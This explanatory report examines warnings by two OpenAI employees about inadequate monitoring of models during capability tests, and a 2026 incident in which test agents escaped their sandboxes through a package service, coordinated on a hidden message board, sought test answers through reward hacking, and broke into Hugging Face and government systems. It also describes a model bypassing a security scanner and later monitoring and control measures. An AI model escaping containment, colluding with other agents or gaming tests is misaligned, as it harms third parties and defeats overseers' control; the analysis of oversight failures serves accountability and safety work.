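# The 2026 emails in which OpenAI employees warned executives that new models were not properly monitored during testing

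## How OpenAI tests new models, and what happened in July 2026

OpenAI, the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, tests new AI models before releasing them to find out what they can do, including things customers should not be able to do with them, such as breaking into computers. In July 2026, models in a hacking test got out onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets for developers. On September 29, the New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months before the break-in to warn that the company was not appropriately monitoring its newest models during testing.

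### What a capability test is

Developers run capability tests before releasing a model to measure what it can do, including dangerous things. A high score on a hacking test means that the model needs strong protections before the public can use it. In its technical report on the July incident, OpenAI gave this as the reason for running such tests. The company also runs them on models it never intends to sell.

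The test in July was ExploitGym, which OpenAI uses but academics in Germany and the United States designed. Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) presented it in May in *ExploitGym*. Staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are co-authors of the paper. They commented on the design, arranged access to their companies' models and helped with some of the runs.

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, each based on a real flaw in real software. Of these, 520 involve ordinary programs, 185 involve the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, and 193 involve the core of the Linux operating system. The model receives the program's source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It then has to build an attack that makes the target run code it should never run. The test generates a secret value, the "flag", and stores it where only a successful attack should be able to reach it. The model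 proves it has succeeded by submitting the flag.

A model might get the flag without using the intended flaw, so Wang and colleagues added a second check, in which another AI model reads the record of the run and judges whether the attack used that flaw. With two hours per task, the best performer in their paper, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, solved 157 tasks, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 120. Some tasks may have no solution. OpenAI later reported that none of its models had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks.

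A model that only writes text cannot attempt these tasks, so testers run it as an agent that works by itself, using tools such as a command line or a browser. Because the tasks involve hacking, they put the agent in a sandbox, a closed computer environment meant to keep it away from the internet and the company's other systems. OpenAI's sandboxes are isolated virtual computers in the cloud.

The sandboxes had no internet connection of their own, but they could reach an internal service called Artifactory, which fetched software packages from the internet and kept copies. OpenAI allowed this because programming work constantly requires ready-made packages, and it did not want its agents downloading them directly. Artifactory is a commercial product that OpenAI hosted itself. In July it became the agents' main way out of the sandboxes.

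### Safeguards and monitoring

Safeguards make a model refuse dangerous actions or block it from carrying them out. The versions of OpenAI's models that customers use have several layers of safeguards. OpenAI trains the models to refuse some requests, and separate programs called classifiers detect dangerous hacking work and stop it. The models also have standing instructions to stay within set limits, and in some products a second model reviews risky actions before they go ahead.

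OpenAI switches some of this off in a capability test, because if a model refuses to hack, the tester learns nothing about what it could do for somebody who found a way around the refusal. Wang and colleagues also ran their main experiments with safeguards disabled, under special access programs, because they wanted to find the upper limit of what the models could do.

After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model attacked computer systems outside its task while working on ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could be more than a hundred times lower when the model ran with the software and instructions that ChatGPT customers get. When a test leaves these out, safety depends mostly on the sandbox containing the model, and on someone noticing if it doesn't.

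Monitoring means watching what a model does or writes during a run, using software or people, so that someone can notice a problem and step in. Some monitoring is ordinary computer security, with tools that raise an alert over unusual network traffic or account use. Another kind is specific to AI. Current models write out their reasoning steps, called a "chain of thought", before they act, and a monitor can check those steps for signs of trouble. Such signs can be explicit. During the July break-in, one agent wrote that what it was doing to Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", and in the same passage returned to the goal of finding a solution.

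The employees' warning was about monitoring, which is easy to confuse with safeguards, and much of the argument over the emails depends on the difference. Safeguards can spoil a capability test because they may stop the model from doing what the test is meant to measure. Monitoring need not interfere, since a company can let an agent attack the test target freely and still watch for attacks on anything else. The need to switch off safeguards therefore doesn't justify leaving a test unmonitored. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also discusses the missing customer safeguards separately from the chain-of-thought monitors, which did not run on these tests.

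### The Hugging Face intrusion

In May, agents in training runs had already used Artifactory to leave one another notes without permission and to reach the internet. By July 4, agents were using the service so heavily that it went down. OpenAI rebuilt it, fixed the weaknesses it knew of and restarted its hacking tests on July 7. On July 8, agents were on the internet again through a weakness nobody had known about, and they had a new message board.

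The agents were working on separate tasks and had no legitimate reason to communicate, but the message board made what one agent found available to all the others. They shared access details and tools and split up the work, and some described themselves as a "swarm".

The agents were looking for the answers to the test. Those stuck on ExploitGym tasks began searching for solutions elsewhere, and Hugging Face, which hosts many AI test datasets, was a plausible place to find them. They were mostly stuck on tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. There were 198 such tasks, and 93% of the tasks that came up on the message board were among them. Researchers call this sort of cheating reward hacking, meaning that a model gets a rewarded result by a route the designers did not intend.

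The break-in also did nothing for the agents' scores. By OpenAI's account, most of them already had the flag, which they had worked out by cheating. But some had found the ExploitGym paper online and read that a flag alone was not enough because of the second check. This was one reason they kept going at Hugging Face for days, though OpenAI's in-house version of the test had no second check.

On July 9, before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems, one of them took over an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the internet. Agents later used it as a base for the attack. Modal's technology chief, Akshat Bubna, confirmed the episode in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) and said that Modal's own platform was not compromised. On July 10 an agent found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posted them to the message board.

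The compromise of Hugging Face itself lasted from July 11 to July 13. Agents ran their own code on 41 production workers, the server units that process datasets for the live website. In under 13 hours, they went from access to a single worker to administrator-level control over several groups of machines. They also took passwords and keys for other internal services, copied some private data and downloaded four private repositories of Hugging Face's source code. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports more than 17,000 recorded events of agent activity. The company found no sign that anyone had tampered with its public models and datasets.

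A few agents read the message board, wrote in their reasoning that this was hacking or plainly unethical, and declined to take part.

Two models powered the agents that broke into Hugging Face. Most of the work was by an internal research model that was not meant to become a product. It was about the size of OpenAI's commercial model GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. Only a small number of staff used it. The other model was a test version of GPT-5.6 Sol with reduced safeguards. It did less, but one of its agents ran code on a Hugging Face worker, and another copied private data into a public dataset.

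OpenAI's first public statement called the research model "pre-release". A week later the company corrected this, writing that it had never meant to release the model. The correction is relevant to the emails because the executives' reported reply was about releasing models on time.

The agents also attacked OpenAI's own systems. By July 19 they had full administrator access to one of its research clusters, and on the same day a third model regained control of Artifactory using keys that earlier agents had left behind. That model came from the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next release, but the later stages of its training were different. OpenAI said that none of these events affected customer data or the operation of its products.

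### How the intrusion became public

Hugging Face detected the break-in and disclosed it on July 16. It described the attacker as an autonomous system of AI agents and said that it did not know which model was behind it. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that the company had also reported the attack to law enforcement. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyze the attack with commercial AI models, the models' safeguards blocked them, because a request full of real attack commands looks much the same whether it comes from an attacker or a victim. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that they could run on their own machines.

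OpenAI did not know at first that its own models had caused the break-in. On July 17 it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Its staff began to work out what had happened only after an internal security alert on July 19. The next day, the two companies compared their findings and saw that the same stolen credentials appeared in both investigations. On July 21, eight days after the intrusion ended, OpenAI (2026) publicly named its own models as the cause. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

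In late July, Hugging Face published a long reconstruction of the attack, while OpenAI added a short update to its earlier post. Forlini (2026) pointed out the contrast in her headline, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. OpenAI published its full technical report on August 26. The same day, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the research group Redwood Research published their own investigation of how the models had behaved.

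### Other incidents disclosed by the end of September

The intrusion took place in July. The Times reported on the emails in September. Many of the disclosures about other OpenAI agents also came that month, some concerning events before the intrusion. Part of the delay comes from how OpenAI classified these cases. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* explained that the company treated the Hugging Face intrusion as a traditional security incident and disclosed it within a day of making the connection. OpenAI treated a later case, in which agents misused public wikis, as "misalignment", meaning unwanted model behavior, and conceded that it needed to expand its practice for disclosing such behavior.

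By date of disclosure, the main cases were these:

- July 20: OpenAI described how it had paused a pre-release model that escaped its sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, a case that Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* kept separate from the intrusion.
- August 4: OpenAI (2026) reported that two outside companies or groups testing its models had seen model activity go beyond the limits of the test.
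- September 4: Four independent researchers revealed that OpenAI agents on a web research task had spent weeks swapping thousands of messages on public wikis, as Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, recounted. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI was working on a framework for reporting such incidents.
- September 23: Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that an OpenAI agent had breached a Medicare data portal. TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026) dated the breach to June 18, before the Hugging Face intrusion, and gave the agent's task as research on public spending on medicines. OpenAI itself had not known for months, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website*.
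- September 25: OpenAI disclosed that its agents had accessed public information on two websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, and data from the Census Bureau. Huamani and Burke (2026), in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*, added a finding by the research lab Transluce: agents that appeared to be OpenAI's had tried, and failed, to hack a Department of Education site.
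- September 28: Arete News' *OpenAI ‘rogue AI’ incident tests safeguards debated at U.N* (2026) reported that OpenAI had notified the UN's trade and development agency of activity that targeted its system more than 16,000 times. Hale (2026), in *OpenAI agents allegedly scanned a UN data hub over 16,000 times*, put the period at three months.
- September 29: OpenAI apologized to Australia for failing to notify its government promptly, as Smalley and Greig (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, reported. The Times published its report on the emails the same day.

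## What the New York Times reported about the emails

Sheera Frenkel, Dustin Volz and Dylan Freedman wrote the Times report, and later accounts of the emails are based on it. Its first six paragraphs, which describe the whole exchange between the employees and the executives, appeared in English in Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). Two Chinese translations from the next day cover nearly all of the report: 凤凰网's *美媒：OpenAI AI失控前已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026), on the news site ifeng, and 杨's *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026), on the technology site DoNews. Both include what the employees said about earlier complaints and about who runs security at OpenAI. Because they are translations, their wording is less reliable than that of the English paragraphs.

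### The warning

Two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to say they were worried that the company was not appropriately monitoring its newest models during testing. The reporters cite messages that the Times viewed, which makes this the best-supported claim in their report. An email from before July is much better evidence than somebody's memory of it in September. By then everyone knew about Hugging Face, and someone recalling a vague worry from months earlier could easily have turned it into a precise prediction.

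"Viewed" means only that the reporters read the emails. The Times did not publish them, and no version of the story quotes them, so the public has only a one-sentence paraphrase of the warning. It is also unclear whether the reporters saw whole conversations or a few messages that someone had selected.

The Times wrote that the models were not being "appropriately monitored" during "testing to gauge the technology's sophistication and to ...". It is unclear whether the words from "to gauge" onward describe the testing or the monitoring.

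If the words describe the testing, the employees were talking about capability tests and thought that nobody was watching the models properly while those tests ran. If the words describe the monitoring, the employees were also telling executives that it was too poor for OpenAI to judge how advanced its models were or to keep them secure. That would have been serious, because a company has to choose a model's sandbox based on what it thinks the model can do.

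The Chinese translations differ on this point. In 凤凰网's version, the employees feared that without proper monitoring, the company could neither assess how advanced the technology was nor make sure the models were safe. In 杨's version, the monitoring fell short during the tests, which were supposed to measure the models' abilities and keep the models safe.

The second version is probably right, since a newspaper might use "testing to gauge the technology's sophistication" to explain a capability test to readers who have never heard of one. Either way, the employees complained about monitoring. It is unclear whether they also told executives that the company did not know what its models could do.

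The phrase "to secure the models" is also ambiguous. It could mean preventing the models from doing harm or preventing their theft. The Chinese versions don't resolve this, because they use *anquan*, which covers both safety and security. If the employees were worried about theft, their warning would have had much less to do with the July break-in. The break-in makes the first meaning seem obvious now, but the employees wrote before it happened.

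The word "appropriately" suggests that OpenAI did some monitoring and that the employees found it inadequate. The Times did not report that they said the tests were entirely unmonitored.

### The executives' reply and what followed

According to the Times, executives told the two employees that the tests had to move forward as quickly as possible so that the company could release the models on time. The source of this claim is less clear. The Times does not attribute it directly, but cites messages it viewed in the sentence before and the employees in the sentence after.

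A little later the reporters refer to "exchanges between OpenAI employees and executives", so they probably saw emails going in both directions. But an executive could also have given the answer in a meeting or a call, in which case the Times would have heard it from the employees.

The wording is also the reporters'. The case against the executives rests mostly on the phrases "as quickly as possible" and "on time", and readers can't tell whether any executive wrote something that blunt. The Times's sentence might report all of a one-line dismissal, or it might give the gist of a longer and quite different reply, in which an executive explained what monitoring was already in place, gave reasons for thinking it was enough, and ended with a line about the schedule.

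The Times also reports that OpenAI introduced no additional security protocols. It cites no document for this, only the employees, whom it does not name because they lacked permission to speak publicly on sensitive matters. The English text seems to mean the same two people who sent the emails, and 杨 explicitly reads it that way, which would make the people who complained the only stated source for what happened afterward.

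The two employees may still be right, since people who have asked for a change usually notice whether it comes. But they can't easily be sure that a company the size of OpenAI did nothing, because managers can tighten monitoring without telling the people who complained. How reliable their account is depends on their jobs, since somebody who ran the tests would know whether the monitoring had changed, while somebody in another department might not.

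The claim also has no end date, so it could cover the few weeks after the emails or the whole time up to July. OpenAI has since acknowledged that its chain-of-thought monitors did not run on the July tests. That fits what the employees said, but it doesn't show whether or how the company responded to them.

The Times opens with a blunter claim, that executives ignored the two employees. Since somebody answered them, "ignored" has to mean that nothing changed, and that again depends on the employees' word. If the reporters saw the answer in writing, it is stronger evidence against the executives, because it would show that people at the top read the warning and could not later say that nobody had told them.

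Some retellings go further than the report. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) carries the article's opening beneath an AI-generated summary in which executives ignore the concerns to meet release deadlines. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman reported a warning, an answer about speed, and a lack of new protocols. They did not write in the article's opening that the deadline was the reason for the inaction, though that is a natural conclusion.

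Later repetition of the Times's report has not added evidence. On October 29, twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, repeated the warnings and the executives' answer in a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that the letter cites the Times as its source for both.

The one fact the lawmakers added was that OpenAI had answered an earlier letter from Casar on August 31, almost a month before the Times report, without mentioning the employees' warnings. How much that omission matters depends on what Casar had asked. OpenAI's statement to the Times, at least in the Chinese versions, is about security in general and neither confirms nor denies the emails.

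A later Reuters story, carried by AsiaOne as *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), does not confirm the Times's report because it concerns security, not how OpenAI monitored models in tests. It relies on five people familiar with the matter rather than the messages the Times viewed. They described staff taking security concerns to top leaders and the board, beginning before the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022. Those employees feared that outsiders, including foreign governments, could get at OpenAI's technology too easily.

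### Earlier complaints and the security software

According to the fuller Chinese versions, two employees told the Times that staff had also been raising concerns for months about possible security problems in the testing of models, including inadequate monitoring. The Times cites no other source for this. The two are presumably the employees who wrote the emails, but Chinese has no word for "the", so the translations would read the same if they were a different pair.

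The employees also said that each time, the company either ignored the concern or acted too slowly. This is milder than the article's opening, because it implies that OpenAI did sometimes respond. Neither Chinese version explains which concerns got a slow response and which got none, or what the company eventually did. The employees' other statement, that no new protocols followed the emails, suggests that monitoring was among the concerns that led to no change.

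Staff had also asked about flaws in the software that OpenAI uses to manage its day-to-day security. 凤凰网 attributes this to messages the Times viewed, but 杨 does not. The reporters probably saw these messages, since a translator is more likely to drop an attribution than to invent one. If so, they had written evidence of two separate complaints, one about monitoring models during tests and one about the company's security software.

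The evidence for the second complaint is weaker. In 凤凰网's translation, staff asked whether the software had flaws, while in 杨's they challenged it as flawed. The first is a weaker claim, because staff could ask about flaws without having found any. Neither translation names the software or the staff involved, or gives the company's answer. It is also unclear whether the questions went to executives, as the emails did.

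Neither version mentions Artifactory, the package service through which the agents got out of their sandboxes, and people don't normally call a package service security software. If these questions had been about Artifactory, staff would have been pointing to the weakness the agents used, but OpenAI described the weakness that the agents exploited on July 8 as previously unknown.

The employees expected more problems to come out. They said that at the end of September OpenAI was still reviewing what its new models had done during tests, and hackers were still warning it about flaws it had not fixed. The reporters presented the employees' complaints as part of a pattern, along with those of outside researchers who said that OpenAI had at first disregarded their bug reports.

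### When the employees wrote, and about which models

Several basic facts are missing from the English paragraphs and from both Chinese versions:

- the names and jobs of the two employees
- the names of the executives who received the emails, and of those who answered
- the dates of the emails and of the reply
- the text of the emails
- the models and the tests that the employees had in mind

The Times dates the employees' warnings only to "months before" OpenAI's AI "went rogue". This is imprecise, because OpenAI's agents were already misbehaving in May and one of them breached the Australian Medicare portal on June 18. In a post on X the same day, Freedman more specifically dated the warnings to months before the Hugging Face incident and the related cyberattacks. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the post.

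Counting back from July 11, when the break-in at Hugging Face began, gives a rough latest date for the emails. "Months" means at least two, so the employees wrote no later than about the second week of May, or perhaps late May if the reporters rounded up. If "related cyberattacks" includes the Medicare breach, the latest date moves back to mid-April. The description sets no earliest date, and emails from the winter would fit it just as well.

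It matters which it was, because the trouble with the agents began in May, when OpenAI says they first used Artifactory to leave one another notes. OpenAI staff also said at Black Hat, a computer security conference, that it began in May, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The company says the behavior behind the intrusion began more than two months before the intrusion itself, so in early May at the latest.

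If the employees wrote in May, they may have been reacting to something they had seen agents do. In March, the agents had not yet begun to use Artifactory in this way, so a warning then would have been about how the company ran its tests. That would show more foresight, but it would also give the executives a somewhat better excuse, because a general worry about monitoring is easier to put off than a report that agents are already leaving one another notes.

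None of the versions reports that the emails mentioned an incident, Artifactory, or agents communicating. The emails are therefore not evidence that executives knew what the agents were doing that spring. They do suggest that the executives had about two months, possibly much longer, to improve the monitoring before the agents got out on July 8.

The date would also help identify which models the employees meant by "newest". OpenAI had GPT-5.5 by May and was testing GPT-5.6 Sol by July. The employees might have meant either of these, or a model OpenAI has never publicly named.

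The executives' reply fits GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial product, better than it fits the internal research model that did most of the break-in, which had no release date to meet. But emails from early in the year might predate the tests of both models, so it is safer to read them as a warning about how OpenAI runs tests than about the particular models that attacked Hugging Face.

### Who received the emails

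The Times describes the recipients only as "top executives". In a different passage, which both Chinese versions include, employees said that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the daily decisions about security, and that Altman was not deeply involved in it.

The Times report doesn't establish that the employees wrote to Brockman and Stuckey, or that either of them sent the answer about releasing on time. The passage about Brockman and Stuckey describes who usually makes decisions and doesn't mention the emails. It also covers only "many" daily decisions, so other people made the rest. The reported answer was about how fast tests had to go and when models had to ship. A chief information security officer is not the obvious person to set a release date, and the executives in charge of research or products could just as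 well have replied.

The passage also doesn't rule out Altman as a recipient. An executive who leaves security to others can still get emails about it, and employees who think the responsible managers aren't listening often write to those managers' boss.

Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety until that summer, would have been a natural person to write to about monitoring, but nothing indicates that he received the emails. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) reported on July 12, the second day of the break-in at Hugging Face, that he was leaving. Nothing indicates that his departure had anything to do with the emails.

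Responsibility for safety is also spread over several committees. When OpenAI fired three of its safety researchers in October, they addressed their protest to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. Korbak, Wang and Balesni explained in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that they chose these bodies because each is responsible for overseeing safety at the company. An employee worried about how OpenAI tests its models could therefore have emailed many different people or committees, and Brockman's and Stuckey's role in daily security does little to show which.

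The division of work may also have changed after the emails, since employees described it to the Times in September, several months later. Two people cited in the Reuters story that AsiaOne carried said that by early November Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive who oversees product development, had recently taken charge of an effort to secure OpenAI's internal systems. One of them said he had moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure in August. That was after the intrusion and before the Times published, so the employees' description of Brockman and Stuckey may have left out someone making large decisions about security.

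## How employees, critics and OpenAI explain the executives' reply

The Times reported that OpenAI's executives responded to a concern about monitoring by citing the release schedule. The employees and several outside critics believe the executives knowingly put the release date before safety. OpenAI says it was already improving its practices and has changed them a great deal since July. Others, including a researcher who left OpenAI in April, blame competition, which they think would push the leaders of any top AI company to give the same answer.

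### Ignoring a warning and refusing one

The executives answered the two employees' email, so "refused" is more accurate than "ignored", the word the Times used. "Ignored" suggests that nobody opened the email, or that somebody read it and forgot. The difference affects who was at fault and what would fix the problem.

If executives don't read a warning, they never learn of the danger. They can still be at fault for running a company where warnings get lost, and the remedy is to make sure warnings reach them. Executives who read a warning and reject it know that someone close to the work is worried. Better delivery won't help then, but it might help to give the decision to someone who isn't also responsible for the release date.

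Some warning signs at OpenAI did get lost. In late May, a team there saw an agent using the improvised message board and other agents reaching the internet when they should not have. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the Artifactory outage in early July did not know the message board existed. In August the company promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams have to respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. Such rules help when managers don't know about a problem that engineers have seen, but they would have done little for the two employees, whose warning had already reached top executives.

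Another change from August might have helped more. When OpenAI's monitoring system raises one of its most severe alerts, staff have 30 minutes to confirm it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are supposed to pause the activity, whatever the launch date. But this rule only works where a monitor is running, and the employees were complaining that the monitoring wasn't good enough.

Executives can reasonably turn down some warnings, since they hear more worries than they can act on. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's main policy on dangerous capabilities, lets its leadership approve or reject safeguards recommended by the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of leaders. A committee of the board oversees those decisions.

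It is not known whether anyone told that committee about the employees' emails, and the framework may not have required it. In the April 2025 version, the group's recommendations concern the safeguards a model needs before deployment, while the employees were worried about testing. The framework also required safeguards during development for models that reached its highest risk level, "Critical". On August 7, months after the emails, OpenAI concluded that its Astra model might have reached that level. An executive could therefore have refused the employees' request without breaking the framework or triggering the board's oversight.

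The Times's word "ignored" still has some justification, because the reply as reported gives no reason to think the monitoring was good enough. People often feel ignored, understandably, when an answer misses their point. If the full reply did defend the monitoring, the word would be unfair to whoever wrote it.

The reply also makes sense only if better monitoring would have slowed the tests. That is plausible, because monitoring takes engineering work and computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring system uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity it watches. Staff also have to investigate the alerts and sometimes stop a run. So the executives may have been right that monitoring and speed were in conflict, but a company as large as OpenAI could have planned for the extra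 computing power with a few months' notice.

### The argument that executives put the release date before safety

The two employees base their case on the executives' answer and on what they describe as the company's failure to act on this and earlier concerns. After talking to top leaders and the board, some of the staff in the Reuters story that AsiaOne carried similarly had the impression that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

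Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, summed up the affair on the day the Times report came out as "Greedy company makes bad choice that causes chaos", and added that the government had done nothing to stop it. He wants OpenAI to replace its management, but he expects the board to do nothing and thinks the board should then be liable for letting things continue.

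Marcus also expects the Times's headline to be "Exhibit One" if anyone sues OpenAI over the damage its agents did. He predicts high punitive damages, which are added to the victim's compensation to punish the company. He compares the case to the Ford Pinto scandal. Ford sold the Pinto in the 1970s even though its own crash tests had shown that a rear-end collision could rupture the fuel tank. A California jury later awarded heavy punitive damages to a boy who was severely burned in a Pinto fire.

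The comparison is good in that both cases depend on what managers knew beforehand. California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, allows punitive damages against a company when an officer or senior manager consciously disregarded other people's safety. A warning that reached top executives and a written refusal would be useful evidence of that. A newspaper headline would be much less useful, but a lawsuit could force OpenAI to hand over the emails, and the public would then learn what the executives wrote.

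Ford knew about a far more specific danger, though, because it had test results for a particular part of a particular car. As far as the Times reported, the OpenAI employees named no particular danger. OpenAI's lawyers could argue that executives cannot consciously disregard a danger that nobody described to them. That defense would be much weaker if the emails mentioned agents leaving one another notes or reaching the internet.

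OpenAI might also argue that the agents acted on their own, since no human told them to attack Hugging Face. Marcus rejects this in an aside, writing that the agents "do what they are programmed to do". Taken literally, that is wrong because nobody programmed the attack, but OpenAI did train the agents. Its own investigation found that elaborate cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the internal research model. The training then rewarded the cheating, which the company thinks may have encouraged similar tactics in the July tests. It's reasonable to hold a company responsible for what it trained a model to do, even by accident.

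Marcus also thinks the emails show that OpenAI needs serious regulation, and that they make Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, look foolish. Huang had recently argued that people could trust AI companies not to release a model that had a problem. OpenAI gave that argument some support the day before the Times report, when it said that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because researchers had raised safety concerns. But a promise not to release bad models would not have protected Hugging Face, because the damage happened during a test.

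Joshua Saxe, chief technology officer of the AI security company Abundant Security, made a milder criticism in the Times report. In 凤凰网's translation, he says OpenAI's security is about what one would expect from a research lab that had grown at astonishing speed for four years and cared more about beating its competitors than about protecting its own infrastructure. He was describing the company's security in general, and nothing suggests that he had seen the emails. His explanation also doesn't require that any executive knowingly accepted a danger, because fast growth alone can leave a company with weak security.

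David Robinson called OpenAI's culture "broken" in an October essay in The Atlantic. If he is right, Marcus's remedy would not be enough, because new executives would face the same pressures and lead staff who were used to the old ways of working.

OpenAI has left itself open to criticism by explaining the technical causes of the intrusion in much more detail than the decisions behind it. In its public summary, OpenAI does not say who decided to run the July tests without chain-of-thought monitors, or whether anyone had objected. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that OpenAI's technical report contained little self-reflection about decision-making and safety culture. The emails, which concern both subjects, became public a month later.

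The critics' case is weak where it claims that executives *knowingly* put the launch date first. If the Times's account is right, the executives knew about the complaint and cared about the schedule, but they may not have believed the tests were dangerous. OpenAI says it had tested the sandbox, so an executive might sincerely have thought it would hold. That would be a poor reason to go without monitoring, which a company relies on when its sandbox fails. But the refusal would then be a serious misjudgment of the risk, which is a lesser charge than accepting a known danger for the sake of a launch.

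If the critics are right, the people who refused are responsible, and so are any board members who knew about it and did nothing. They would be responsible whether or not the agents went on to attack anybody, because it is wrong for a manager to knowingly run a dangerous test to meet a deadline, even if the test goes well.

### OpenAI's argument that it was improving

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri responded for the company in the Times report. According to 凤凰网, he said OpenAI takes every security report or concern seriously, has internal channels for raising safety issues, and acts immediately on flaws that outside researchers find. He also said the company keeps improving its practices as its models become more capable, but recognizes that it has to move faster. He added that it had slowed some of its AI development and was making research and testing more secure.

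Little of this answers the employees. They had been able to send their warning to top executives, and the dispute is about the reply. Pusateri's remark about having to move faster comes closest to conceding their point, since the employees also said that the company was sometimes too slow to act. In November another spokeswoman, Elana Widmann, responded to the employees in the Reuters story by saying that OpenAI is one of the most targeted organizations in the world and invests heavily in security. Her answer was about protecting the company from spies and criminals, and did not cover the monitoring of tests.

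What OpenAI published in August supports a better defense of the executives. Before the intrusion, the company was already running chain-of-thought monitors on many of its most advanced training runs and on a large majority of its staff's use of coding agents. It had focused on these areas, where capable models had access to tools, sensitive systems and networks, because it considered them the riskiest. Capability tests took place in sandboxes, so they may have seemed less dangerous.

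A company that extends its monitoring to the riskiest areas first will leave gaps for a while. An executive who received a complaint about one of these gaps could reasonably have replied that the company would get to it later and that testing should continue in the meantime. OpenAI described its priorities in general terms and didn't mention the emails, so it isn't known whether any executive reasoned this way. If one did, the ranking of risks turned out to be wrong, as two employees had warned the company.

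OpenAI had also shown that it could stop using a model when it saw problems. In July it published an account of a model that worked on its own for long periods and had deliberately bypassed a security scanner. OpenAI had responded by pausing internal use of the model and rebuilding its monitoring to examine whole sequences of actions, not just single steps. It published the account within days of discovering the Hugging Face intrusion. Rebuilding a monitoring system takes longer than that, so OpenAI probably did most of the work before the discovery.

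This is evidence that OpenAI was improving before the intrusion. But in that case the company was reacting to something a model had already done, while the two employees, as far as anyone knows, were asking it to act before anything had happened. The pause also applied to a model that staff were using for work, and OpenAI did not extend the improved monitoring to the hacking tests in time.

### Which of OpenAI's measures answer the emails

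Most of the measures that OpenAI's defenders can cite came after the intrusion, and only some are about monitoring. On August 18, OpenAI announced the measure closest to what the employees wanted. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, it requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and all tests in which the model uses tools. (Reinforcement learning is training in which a model tries tasks and gets rewarded for success.) OpenAI conceded the same day that its earlier monitoring had not covered all training and other runs involving tools.

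The rule came four weeks after OpenAI publicly named its models as the source of the attack, whereas the executives probably had at least two months between the emails and the break-in. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because after the break-in OpenAI stopped a lot of other work and moved staff onto safety and security. But it suggests that the company could have extended its monitoring sooner if it had been willing to accept delays, since it already had the monitors and mainly had to run them on more of its work.

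Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI told journalists the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". The company said the intrusion had underscored how urgent they were, but that it also had to consider Astra. If Astra was part of the reason, OpenAI might have expanded its monitoring around that time even without the break-in. But as far as is known, the employees had not given Astra's abilities as their reason, and an improvement in August would have come too late to protect Hugging Face.

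OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and put its largest planned training run on hold. Fortune called this the first time that OpenAI had paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns. The pause bears on the employees' complaint because the company used it partly to expand its monitoring. It is even better evidence about the executives' priorities, since they reportedly would not let the tests slow down in the spring but in August accepted what OpenAI described as great cost and delays to its research.

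Several other measures have more to do with containing models and protecting the company's systems:

- In August came the transfer of production engineers to security that one of Reuters' sources described.
- In OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on October 23, the company described moving its training and testing into offline environments. It had used its own strongest models to attack them, and these had found ways to escape from virtual machines, reach the internet and pass messages between separate tasks.
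- On November 2, OpenAI announced a further round of security testing with researchers from an outside firm, Cathedral.
- On November 18, OpenAI set out its precautions for every stage from research to public release in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), work now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet. Staff can also shut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order.

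Of the items on this list, the two employees would be most likely to see the automatic stop as an answer to their warning, because the stop depends on working monitoring. It came at least six months after they wrote.

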